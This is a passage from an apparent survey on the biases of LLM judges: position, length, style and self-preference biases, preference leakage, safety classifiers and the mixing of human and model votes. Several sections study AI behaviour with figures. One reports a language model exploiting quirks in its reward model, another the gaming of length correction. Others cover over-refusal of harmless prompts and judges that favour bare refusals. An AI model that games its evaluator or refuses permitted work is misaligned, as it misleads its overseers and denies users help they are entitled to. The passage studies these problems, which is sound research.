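Wang and colleagues address this by using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The two verdicts conflict and would count as a tie, but A's average probability is 65%. TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie over both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. Contradictions fell to 6.0% of sets for GPT-4o, and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B.

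A judge's grades can also contradict its comparisons. Wang and colleagues had the same judges grade each response from 1 to 5 and checked whether the response with the higher grade also won the direct comparison. Grades and comparisons conflicted in 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. These rates include pairs with equal grades whenever the comparison had a winner, and a five-point scale produces many equal grades.

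TrustJudge reduces these conflicts by asking for a grade out of 100 and averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. On a five-point scale, for example, a judge may give one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally get a 4, the most likely grade, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. With both changes, conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Ranking methods by GPT-4o's grades could therefore still give a different order from ranking them by its pairwise verdicts.

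The method needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. It also raised GPT-4o's agreement with human-checked labels from 78.7% to 81.5%.

### Length

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer responses by more than their extra content justifies. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested for it in 2024 by telling models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Claude 2.1's win rate against the same GPT-4 Turbo responses rose from 9.2% to 24.4%.

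The correction that AlpacaEval 2 uses is a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test and $b$ the baseline model.

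- **Model.** The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the judge's overall preference for the model over the baseline, once the regression has accounted for the other two terms.
- **Length.** The lengths of the two responses are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so additional text matters less and less. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.
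- **Prompt.** The number $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult prompt $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ allows a model to do relatively better or worse on difficult prompts.

The regression estimates $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and its other parameters separately for each model, so that a new entry doesn't change the old scores. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts, with the length term set to zero.

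Suppose a method has a model term of −0.5 and a $\phi$ of 0.8, and the prompt's term is 0.1. If the method's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline response, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$. The total is then 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. If the response were one standard deviation shorter, the raw chance would be 27%, and removing the length term would raise it to the same 40%.

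The adjustment made a large difference to models trained with preference optimisation. These are some of the results from the leaderboard in March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
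| Snorkel's Mistral model with DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual's Mistral model with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |

The DPO and KTO models had more than twice GPT-4's raw win rate, but after the adjustment all three were within half a point of each other. The adjusted ranking also had a higher rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes across 38 models (0.98, compared with 0.94 for the raw ranking), although that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

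Some length bias remains after the correction. Claude 2.1 scored 30.3% when told to be detailed and 18.2% when told to be concise. The correction can also be gamed. The researchers cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where the response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, as it should be, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

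A more basic objection is that longer answers are sometimes better. If a training method teaches a model to include a template letter for the tenant, the response gets longer because it has become more useful. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit for a real improvement. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because the human raters in their data also favoured long responses. They changed their minds after leaderboard entries exploited the bias to an extent that they thought human raters would not have rewarded.

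Length can be part of quality, so a length-controlled win rate isn't simply a more accurate version of the raw one. It estimates which model would win if both wrote equally long responses. The raw win rate can't distinguish useful detail from padding, so both are worth reporting. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, once on labels from ordinary five-point grades and once on labels from TrustJudge's finer grades. The finer grades raised the raw win rate from 20.9% to 24.2%, but the length-controlled rate only from 19.1% to 20.5%. More than half of the raw improvement accompanied longer responses, and someone would have to read them to find out whether the additional text was useful.

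The bias may also have shrunk since 2024, as Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in their 2026 judges.

### Style over substance

A judge has a style bias if it gives too much weight to tone, formatting or polish relative to accuracy or safety. To test for this, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, took the Arena-Hard responses of their highest-scoring model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with DPO, and rewrote all of them to be worse in one of four specific ways. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses again.

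| Rewrite | What changed | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | Repetitive wording without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| Wrong | One important fact, altered by hand | 13% |
| Concise | As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | An obnoxious, irritating tone | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini did all the rewriting except for the wrong facts, and was told not to change or remove any factual claims. The concise version should therefore contain the same facts, which makes it a better test of length bias than asking a model to be brief. The concise version still lost most of its score. Some of that loss may be fair, since extreme compression can make an explanation harder to follow, and GPT-4o-mini may have dropped some facts despite the instructions.

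The 13% figure for a false statement and the 96% figure for a rude tone are hard to compare because the two rewrites aren't equally severe. The sarcasm affects the whole response, while the error affects only one fact. Most people would also dislike an assistant that insulted them. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge missed the errors or noticed them and gave them little weight. If it missed them, a more knowledgeable judge would solve much of the problem. The best 2026 judges recognise correct answers far better than GPT-4o did, so the penalty for a wrong fact is probably higher now.

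Feuer and colleagues asked four LLM judges to assess completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness along with an overall preference. Across the models they compared, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give style far more weight than the instructions justify. The correlation could also arise if a judge's overall preference determines its style score. In either case, the separate scores don't provide five independent measurements.

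Two corrections are common. One is to tell the judge exactly which criteria matter and how much, which helps only if the judge follows the instructions. The other is to add more features, such as the number of lists, to the length regression. The regression can only correct for features that someone has measured, and a confident tone is much harder to measure than the number of lists. People have even obtained high scores on benchmarks of this kind with outputs that contained no useful information.

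### Self-preference

Judges sometimes favour their own responses. This is hard to measure because a strong model may pick its own response for the good reason that it is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate deserved preference from bias by using only responses of about equal quality:

1. Twenty models each answered the same 100 prompts from AlpacaEval.
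2. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every response from 0 to 10. If the average grades of two responses to a prompt were within 0.25 points, the pair counted as equal.
3. Each of the twenty models judged equal pairs that contained one of its own responses, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it picked its own response both times.
4. Each model also judged equal pairs written by two other models. The researchers designated one response as the target and recorded how often the judge picked it both times.
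5. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could judge at all, using 100 pairs in which one response was better by at least 2.5 points. The last column of the table shows how often each model picked the better response.

| Judge | Picks its own response | Picks the target | Self-preference | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
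| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own responses, and nine favoured those of others. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference even though it also had the highest accuracy on the clear pairs. A self-preference score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never picked the same response in both orders, so it had little opportunity to favour itself.

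The pairs may not have been as equal in quality as the method requires. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. However, when three experts sorted 1,000 responses into groups of similar quality, they agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were deliberately difficult. The main results also held when the researchers varied the limit between 0 and 0.75.

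The subtraction in the last step also fails to remove a judge's general preferences, for example for long responses, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. By their definition, each response in a pair serves as the target once. A preference for long responses raises the second rate when the target is the longer response and lowers it when the target is the shorter one, so the two effects cancel. The second rate is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, whatever the judge prefers. A model that writes long responses and prefers them would get a positive score even if it had no particular preference for its own text.

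Excluding a judge's own text from the comparison removes the bias if the judge favours only that text, but if it favours a style that its text happens to share, every other model with that style still benefits.

The simplest correction for self-preference is to use a judge that isn't among the models being compared. Another option is to use several judges and check whether the ranking changes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* did this with five models and three judges. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged itself. Mistral Large also gave other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, so part of the difference came from general leniency. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, but the models were mostly far apart in quality. A bias of a few points could easily change the ranking of training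 methods that are closer together.

Yang and colleagues tried a different prompt, which asks the judge to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The overall winner is the one that wins on most criteria. In four models with a strong bias, this lowered self-preference by 31.5% on average, but the reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much smaller for the others. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes slightly increased it.

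### When the judge also supplied the training labels

In preference optimisation, a judge can be related to the models under test even if it wrote none of the responses, because it may have supplied their training labels. UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets, has ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. Researchers often train models on it and then evaluate them on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, as Qu and colleagues did for LSC-DPO. A high win rate then shows that the model has learned to write responses that GPT-4 rates highly, which people may not find helpful.

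GPT-4's ratings, which supply UltraFeedback's preference labels, don't always match those of other evaluators. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked UltraFeedback and other datasets with an independent reward model built on Llama-3-8B. It scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of UltraFeedback's pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat the remaining pairs as mislabelled or nearly tied, but the reward model could also be wrong. Either way, a judge from the GPT-4 family is more likely than most to agree with the labels on those pairs.

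*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested for this effect directly. Its experiments used "student" models trained on data generated by a larger model, with the same or a related model as the judge. Judges were clearly biased towards their own students. The bias was stronger for smaller students and certain types of question, and hardest to detect on subjective questions. This is a concern for judging helpfulness, where there is often no correct answer to check a verdict against.

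A simple way to check whether judges favour their own students is to have two judges compare the same responses from student A, which learned from judge A, and student B, which learned from judge B. If judge A prefers student A in 60% of comparisons and judge B prefers it in 45%, response quality can't explain the 15-point gap, because both judges saw the same responses. A general difference in the judges' preferences still could, so a careful study would repeat the test with students that neither judge helped to train.

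A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues shows how training can exploit a particular evaluator's preferences. They split their comparison data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They used one reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning, and the other only to score the result. At first, the two reward models' scores rose together. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and scores from the reward model used for training kept rising without matching gains in the held-out model's scores. The language model had learned to exploit quirks in the reward model it was trained against. Larger reward models were harder to exploit this way.

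A judge that supplied the training labels is in a similar position to the first reward model in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The parallel isn't exact, because DPO doesn't train against a separate reward model, but it does fit the language model to one evaluator's choices. The experiment suggests that using a judge from a different developer than the model that supplied the labels will catch only some of the problem. The two reward models learned from the same pool of workers, so, as the researchers point out, they could share a weakness that comparing them would not reveal. When crowdworkers compared different stages of training, the models had improved, but the Elo scores did not match the reward models' predictions. Judge models from different companies may likewise share preferences, because they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's outputs.

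### Judged wins and independent measures

If judges reward style and familiarity, a method could win more comparisons without getting better at anything else. Feuer and colleagues tested this by combining 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all of which have correct answers. They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each supervised fine-tuned on a different dataset, and trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then compared the models' benchmark scores and judged win rates on Arena-Hard before and after DPO.

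| Fine-tuning data | Judged score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judged score rose for all three models and more than doubled for the first two. Knowledge fell slightly but significantly in all three. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, about 3.5 points for each score. Only the Magpie model became much safer. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was closely related to the model that labelled UltraFeedback, so preference leakage may have inflated the judged gains.

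Feuer and colleagues conclude that judged wins don't correlate with these independent measures. The table alone can't establish that, because it contains only three models, and the one with the largest judged gain also improved most in instruction following and safety. The table does show that a large judged gain can occur with hardly any measurable improvement elsewhere.

They also compared the scores of eight leading models on several public leaderboards. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with correct answers. With only eight models, the true correlation with LiveBench could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on human votes, also correlated only moderately with LiveBench (0.65) and HELM (0.68). Some of the mismatch therefore reflects human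 preferences, and even a judge that imitated them perfectly would show it.

Win rates can be a reasonable measure of preference even if they don't measure knowledge. A model can become more helpful by answering the question more directly or organising its answer better, and neither will raise its score on a multiple-choice test. But this doesn't justify claiming from win rates alone that a method makes models more accurate or less harmful, which Feuer and colleagues say is common.

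Newer results are more favourable to preference training and suggest that preference and measurable skill often go together when models differ widely. Liu, Liu and Cohan ranked 23 models without judging any of their responses, by combining each model's own accuracy as a judge with its score on IFEval, which uses simple rules to check whether a response follows instructions. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. But this correlation may not hold in comparisons of training methods, which usually start from a single SFT model, because the 23 models varied in size and origin.

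Djuhera and colleagues more recently tested DPO on UltraFeedback with two stronger starting models. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed (62.3% to 62.5%), and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 72.4% to 73.3%. The loss of knowledge that Feuer and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable. On IFEval, training on the same labels raised Qwen's score from 68.1% to 75.7% but lowered Llama's from 72.5% to 71.6%. The comparison doesn't include judged win rates, so it doesn't show whether a judge's ratings would have reflected this difference.

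## Judging harmlessness

Asking which of two responses is less harmful often doesn't give a sensible answer. If both are dangerous, the judge still has to name a winner, and if both are completely safe, it has to choose on some basis other than harm. Asking which is more helpful still gives a sensible answer when neither response is very good, because the winner does at least a little more for the user.

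### Less harmful and harmless

Suppose the tenant gives up on writing letters and asks an assistant how to get into the landlord's office at night and take the deposit back. Four models respond:

- **Refusal:** "I can't help with that."
- **Safe and useful answer:** It warns that a break-in is a crime and explains how to claim the deposit in a small claims court.
- **Nonsense:** It consists of a row of question marks and the word "deposit" six times.
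- **Harmful answer:** It gives practical advice on breaking in.

Four criteria put these responses in different orders:

| Response | Less harmful | Safe or unsafe | More helpful, ignoring harm | Safe first, then helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Joint 1st | Safe | 3rd | 2nd |
| Safe and useful answer | Joint 1st | Safe | 2nd | 1st |
| Nonsense | Joint 1st | Safe | 4th | 3rd |
| Harmful answer | 4th | Unsafe | 1st | 4th |

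The first column shows the relative criterion used for the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. It doesn't distinguish between the top three responses, so a broken model beats a harmful baseline as often as a careful model does. In a direct comparison, the judge may even choose the nonsense over the useful answer, because the useful answer mentions break-ins.

A harmful answer can also win under the relative criterion, as often happened in HH-RLHF. For example, the original harmful answer would beat a fifth response that gave the same advice on breaking in and also recommended bringing a weapon.

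The combined criterion in the last column gives the order most people would probably want. But it would also rank the nonsense above an excellent answer with one slightly unsafe sentence, because a safe-or-unsafe label ignores severity. Win rates ignore it too. Five losses for rudeness count the same as five losses for giving usable instructions for violence. Weighting losses by severity would fix this, but someone would have to decide how much worse the instructions are than the rudeness.

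People also agree more on absolute judgements than on rankings. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, kappa works out at about 0.63 for safety labels and 0.22 for harmlessness rankings, assuming chance agreement on a ranking is 50%.

### HarmMetric Eval

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges separate harmful responses from several kinds of harmless ones. It counts a response as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request, and would help somebody carry it out, regardless of any warning elsewhere in the response.

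The dataset pairs each of roughly 270 harmful prompts with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless responses are ordinary safe replies: a refusal, a warning and a suggestion of a legal alternative. Three more answer a different harmful prompt. One repeats the prompt, and one agrees to help but stops before giving any content.

A judge earns half a point on a prompt if it gives every harmful response a higher harm score than every safe one. It earns another half point if it also scores every harmful response above all the irrelevant and empty ones, or a quarter point if the lowest harmful score ties with the highest score among those. Suppose a judge scores the harmful responses 9, 8, 8 and 6 out of 10, the safe ones no higher than 2, and an empty one 7. It earns 0.5 because all the harmful responses score above the safe ones, but one scores below the empty response.

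The table shows results for GPT-4o with four judge prompts from earlier papers. It also includes a specialised safety classifier and ROUGE-1, a decades-old measure that counts the words a response shares with a reference text. Each of the last four columns shows how well the methods separate harmful responses from one type of harmless response.

| Judge or measure | Overall | Refusal | Irrelevant | Repeated prompt | Empty agreement |
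|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, StrongReject prompt | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o, JailbreakBench prompt | 0.730 | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o, Fine-tuning Eval prompt | 0.559 | 0.993 | 0.430 | 0.321 | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o, PAIR prompt | 0.507 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.928 | 0.086 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.392 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.428 | 0.331 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.976 |

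With all four prompts, GPT-4o scored above 0.9 on refusals, warnings and legal suggestions. It did much worse on responses that agreed to a harmful request but provided no harmful content. The JailbreakBench prompt includes an explicit instruction to treat such responses as safe, yet GPT-4o gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. A response that promised a guide to stealing a neighbour's puppy and then stopped got a harm score of 1.0, while one that described methods got 0.67.

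Clearer instructions helped more with irrelevant responses. The StrongReject prompt tells the judge to treat them as refusals, and GPT-4o scored twice as high on them with this prompt as with the vaguer Fine-tuning Eval prompt.

ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. The reference here is a harmful answer, and an empty agreement is too short to contain many of its words, which helps explain ROUGE-1's success. The method needs a harmful reference for every prompt, so it can't easily replace a judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may handle empty agreement better.

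Many of the chosen harmlessness responses in HH-RLHF fail because they have no content, so how a judge treats such responses can change every method's win rate on the harmlessness prompts.

### Missed harm and false alarms

A safety judge can miss an unsafe response or wrongly flag a safe one. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) measured both errors for seven specialised safety judges, using 35,508 responses from four recent models to Chinese prompts that disguised a risky request. Strong general models supplied the reference labels, and three experts checked some of them.

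| Judge | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that called every response safe would score about 80%. WildGuard scored 82% but missed more than three-quarters of the unsafe responses. PolyGuard flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones.

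Qwen3Guard can also label a response "disputed", which is counted as safe in the table. Counting that label as unsafe raises the share of unsafe responses caught to 60.2% and the share of safe responses flagged to 14.9%. A model's reported safety therefore depends partly on how researchers count disputed responses.

These prompts were meant to be difficult. On the undisguised versions, most judges disagreed with the labels in fewer than 8% of cases, but only about 2% of the responses to those versions were unsafe, so the low disagreement rate is weak evidence of how well the judges detect harm.

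Judges differ in whether they more often miss violations or flag acceptable responses. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models against human rights, reports that Fanar (a model built for Arabic), Grok and Gemini more often missed violations. Without examples in its prompt, Fanar missed at least 14 violations for every acceptable response it flagged. Another judge in the study more often flagged acceptable responses.

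*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making speech models safer, reports judge errors that were even more clearly skewed towards false alarms. Human annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger, given advice on prevention or suggested a legal alternative.

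In the tenant's case, that judge might accept the bare refusal and flag the useful answer about the small claims court. If it ranked training methods, it would favour those that teach models to refuse and say nothing else.

Some results are more favourable to judges. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges and three people graded the severity of harm in 80 samples on a scale of 1 to 5. For the models' written reasoning, the average correlation was 0.80 between a judge and a person and 0.74 between two people. With 80 samples, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the judges were not clearly worse than another person would have been.

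*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) used a harder sample of 240 responses that included extra cases on which automatic judges disagreed. Even after discussing their disagreements, the two human raters left 108 responses as ambiguous or partly compliant, and a binary judge has to call each of these safe or unsafe. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear cases (78%).

### Apologies and unfamiliar responses

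Models often apologise when they refuse, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 judges from 2023 and 2024. An apology was added to the start of a response, and the judges were asked whether the original or the edited version was safer. The right answer is a tie, because the harmful content is the same.

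GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Haiku by 67. Command R preferred the other version by 49, and only Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

In a second, more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two models, and the researchers added the apology to every response from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 13 with GPT-4o. If the effect is proportional, apologies in a fifth of a method's responses would add about 3 points, as much as the gap between many neighbouring methods. Models trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data may learn to apologise more often, so the effect could raise their win rates.

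Other surface features had smaller effects. Fake citations lowered win rates by up to 8 points, and longer wording with the same meaning changed them by less than 2.5 points. Position mattered more than any of these, shifting win rates by up to 29 points.

The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 62% to 71% of comparisons, but those that agreed more often weren't reliably more resistant to surface features. A panel of three judges with partly opposing biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it.

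A judge can also fail because the responses differ from those that researchers used to validate it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with four specialised judges, using 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models to harmful requests. Many of the requests had been altered to get past the models' safety training. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

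The title somewhat overstates the result. People labeled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals, so the study mostly measures accuracy on difficult cases. Suppose a judge correctly labels 900 obvious refusals out of 1,000 responses and guesses on the other 100. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the difficult cases.

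On responses to unaltered requests, the judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. A judge whose error rate depends on which model wrote the response can make one method look safer than another when both are equally safe.

Adding judges didn't solve the problem either. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

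### Separating refusal from help

Judges often have to say which response is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. Suppose two methods have these win rates against the same baseline:

| | Method that refuses more | Method that helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75% | 50% |
| Helpfulness | 45% | 70% |
| Equal weights | 60% | 60% |
| Harmlessness counts double | 65% | 57% |
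| Helpfulness counts double | 55% | 63% |

If an overall verdict behaves roughly like a weighted average of helpfulness and harmlessness, the ranking depends on the judge's unstated weights. Two methods can tie at 60% when one gains mainly by refusing and the other by helping, and the overall score won't show the difference.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept the two qualities apart throughout training. They trained a reward model on helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on harm. For a more harmful response $y_h$ and a less harmful one $y_l$, the cost model minimises

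$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, and each $s$ is +1 if annotators labelled that response unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term trains the model to identify the worse response. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it. Two unsafe responses might have costs of 1 and 3, so the first is less harmful than the second but neither counts as harmless.

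The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The training algorithm gives cost more weight when the average exceeds the limit and less when it falls below. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, and none gave as good a balance. But because the limit applies to the average, many safe responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

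Human raters preferred the model after three rounds of training to the original Alpaca-7B, by 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. GPT-4's comparisons imply win rates of 80% and 82%. People also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the unsafe share fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, a level that could not be inferred from an 80% win rate.

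The separate labels were also easier to produce, since annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference. The unified cost model classified 86% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe but ranked only 70% of pairs correctly, so judging whether one response was harmful was easier for the model than judging which of two was more harmful.

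Rankings still add information that yes-or-no labels lack. When Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each type of harm, the trained model's harmlessness win rate against Alpaca-7B was at most 64.5%, compared with 82.6% for the full method. A model they trained on HH-RLHF won 65% of comparisons on helpfulness and 66% on harmlessness, but they noticed that it often declined to answer or left out detail, which neither win rate shows.

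Detecting over-refusal requires harmless prompts. XSTest and OR-Bench use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Suppose one model refuses 95% of unsafe requests and 5% of these harmless ones, while another refuses 99% and 40%. A test with only unsafe prompts would rate the second model as safer and would not detect that it refuses far more harmless requests.

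Counting refusals of risky requests is a poor measure of safety. In tests by Yang, Huang and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 gave refusal-like responses to 32% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 12%, yet 28% of Kimi's responses were unsafe, compared with 24% of DeepSeek's. Such counts also don't measure over-refusal. The researchers point out that they can't measure over-refusal of ordinary requests because their data has no set of harmless prompts.

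### Whether one definition of harm can serve as a standard

All these error rates depend on what the researchers count as harm. Suppose a model gives the tenant confident instructions for opening a type of lock that doesn't exist. *HarmMetric Eval* counts the response as harmless because it is useless, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts it as harmful because the model tried to comply. A judge that flags the response as harmful would therefore be marked wrong only in the first study.

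Both rules are reasonable for different purposes. The first measures how much danger a response creates now. The second measures the model's willingness to help with a harmful request, which would matter more if a later version knew how to open real locks.

Yang, Huang and colleagues apply a stricter rule to translation. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says talk of its dangers only creates panic. The model translates it faithfully. The reference label is "unsafe" because the response repeats the message without a warning, so YuFeng-XGuard's verdict of "safe" counts as an error. A professional translator would probably disagree with that label. The detailed policy behind the labels is private, so outsiders can't tell how many of the judges' other errors are disputes of this kind.

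The argument for a common standard is that without one, harm rates from different papers aren't comparable, and researchers can pick the definition that suits their method. *UDHRBench* uses human rights as its standard, and these have broader support than one company's policy. But rights can conflict, as when free expression protects a statement that demeans somebody, and a judge then has to decide which right matters more.

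HH-RLHF's harmlessness data covers privacy, stereotypes, sexual content and pranks. Chehbouni and colleagues object to putting such different problems under one label, arguing that a fix for leaked personal data may do nothing about social bias. A single harmlessness score can improve because a model has stopped swearing, even if it reveals as many home addresses as before.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation. Reporting a separate rate for each type of harm would let readers weight the harms themselves, but each type would still need a written rule for borderline cases such as the smoking translation.

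## Combining human and model judgements

Suppose a team can pay people to compare a method with the baseline on only 200 prompts but can run an LLM judge on thousands. The team can report the two win rates separately, pool all the votes into one figure, or use the human verdicts to correct the judge's, but these options estimate different quantities.

### Side by side, pooled or corrected

Let $\theta$ be the share of all prompts of the kind tested on which people prefer the method, and $p$ the share on which the judge does. Reporting both win rates gives readers an imprecise estimate of $\theta$, the quantity of interest, and a precise estimate of $p$. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, reported 58% from people and 54% from GPT-4. If both figures cover the same prompts, the gap between them estimates the judge's bias.

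Pooling counts every vote equally. If people cast a share $w$ of the votes, the pooled win rate estimates $w\theta + (1-w)p$, which depends on how many people the team could afford. This can decide which method wins:

| Win rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 50% |
| Judged | 50% | 60% |
| Pooled, 20% of votes from people | 51% | 58% |
| Pooled, 80% of votes from people | 54% | 52% |

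Method A leads in the pooled votes only if people cast more than two-thirds of them. Each additional model vote pulls the pooled figure towards the models' preference rate, $p$, rather than the human rate, $\theta$. The pooled figure doesn't describe the preferences of any group of raters. Taking a majority vote on each prompt has the same problem, because two model judges that share a bias will outvote one person whenever the two models agree. Pooling is harmless when $\theta$ and $p$ are equal, but checking that requires a separate human sample.

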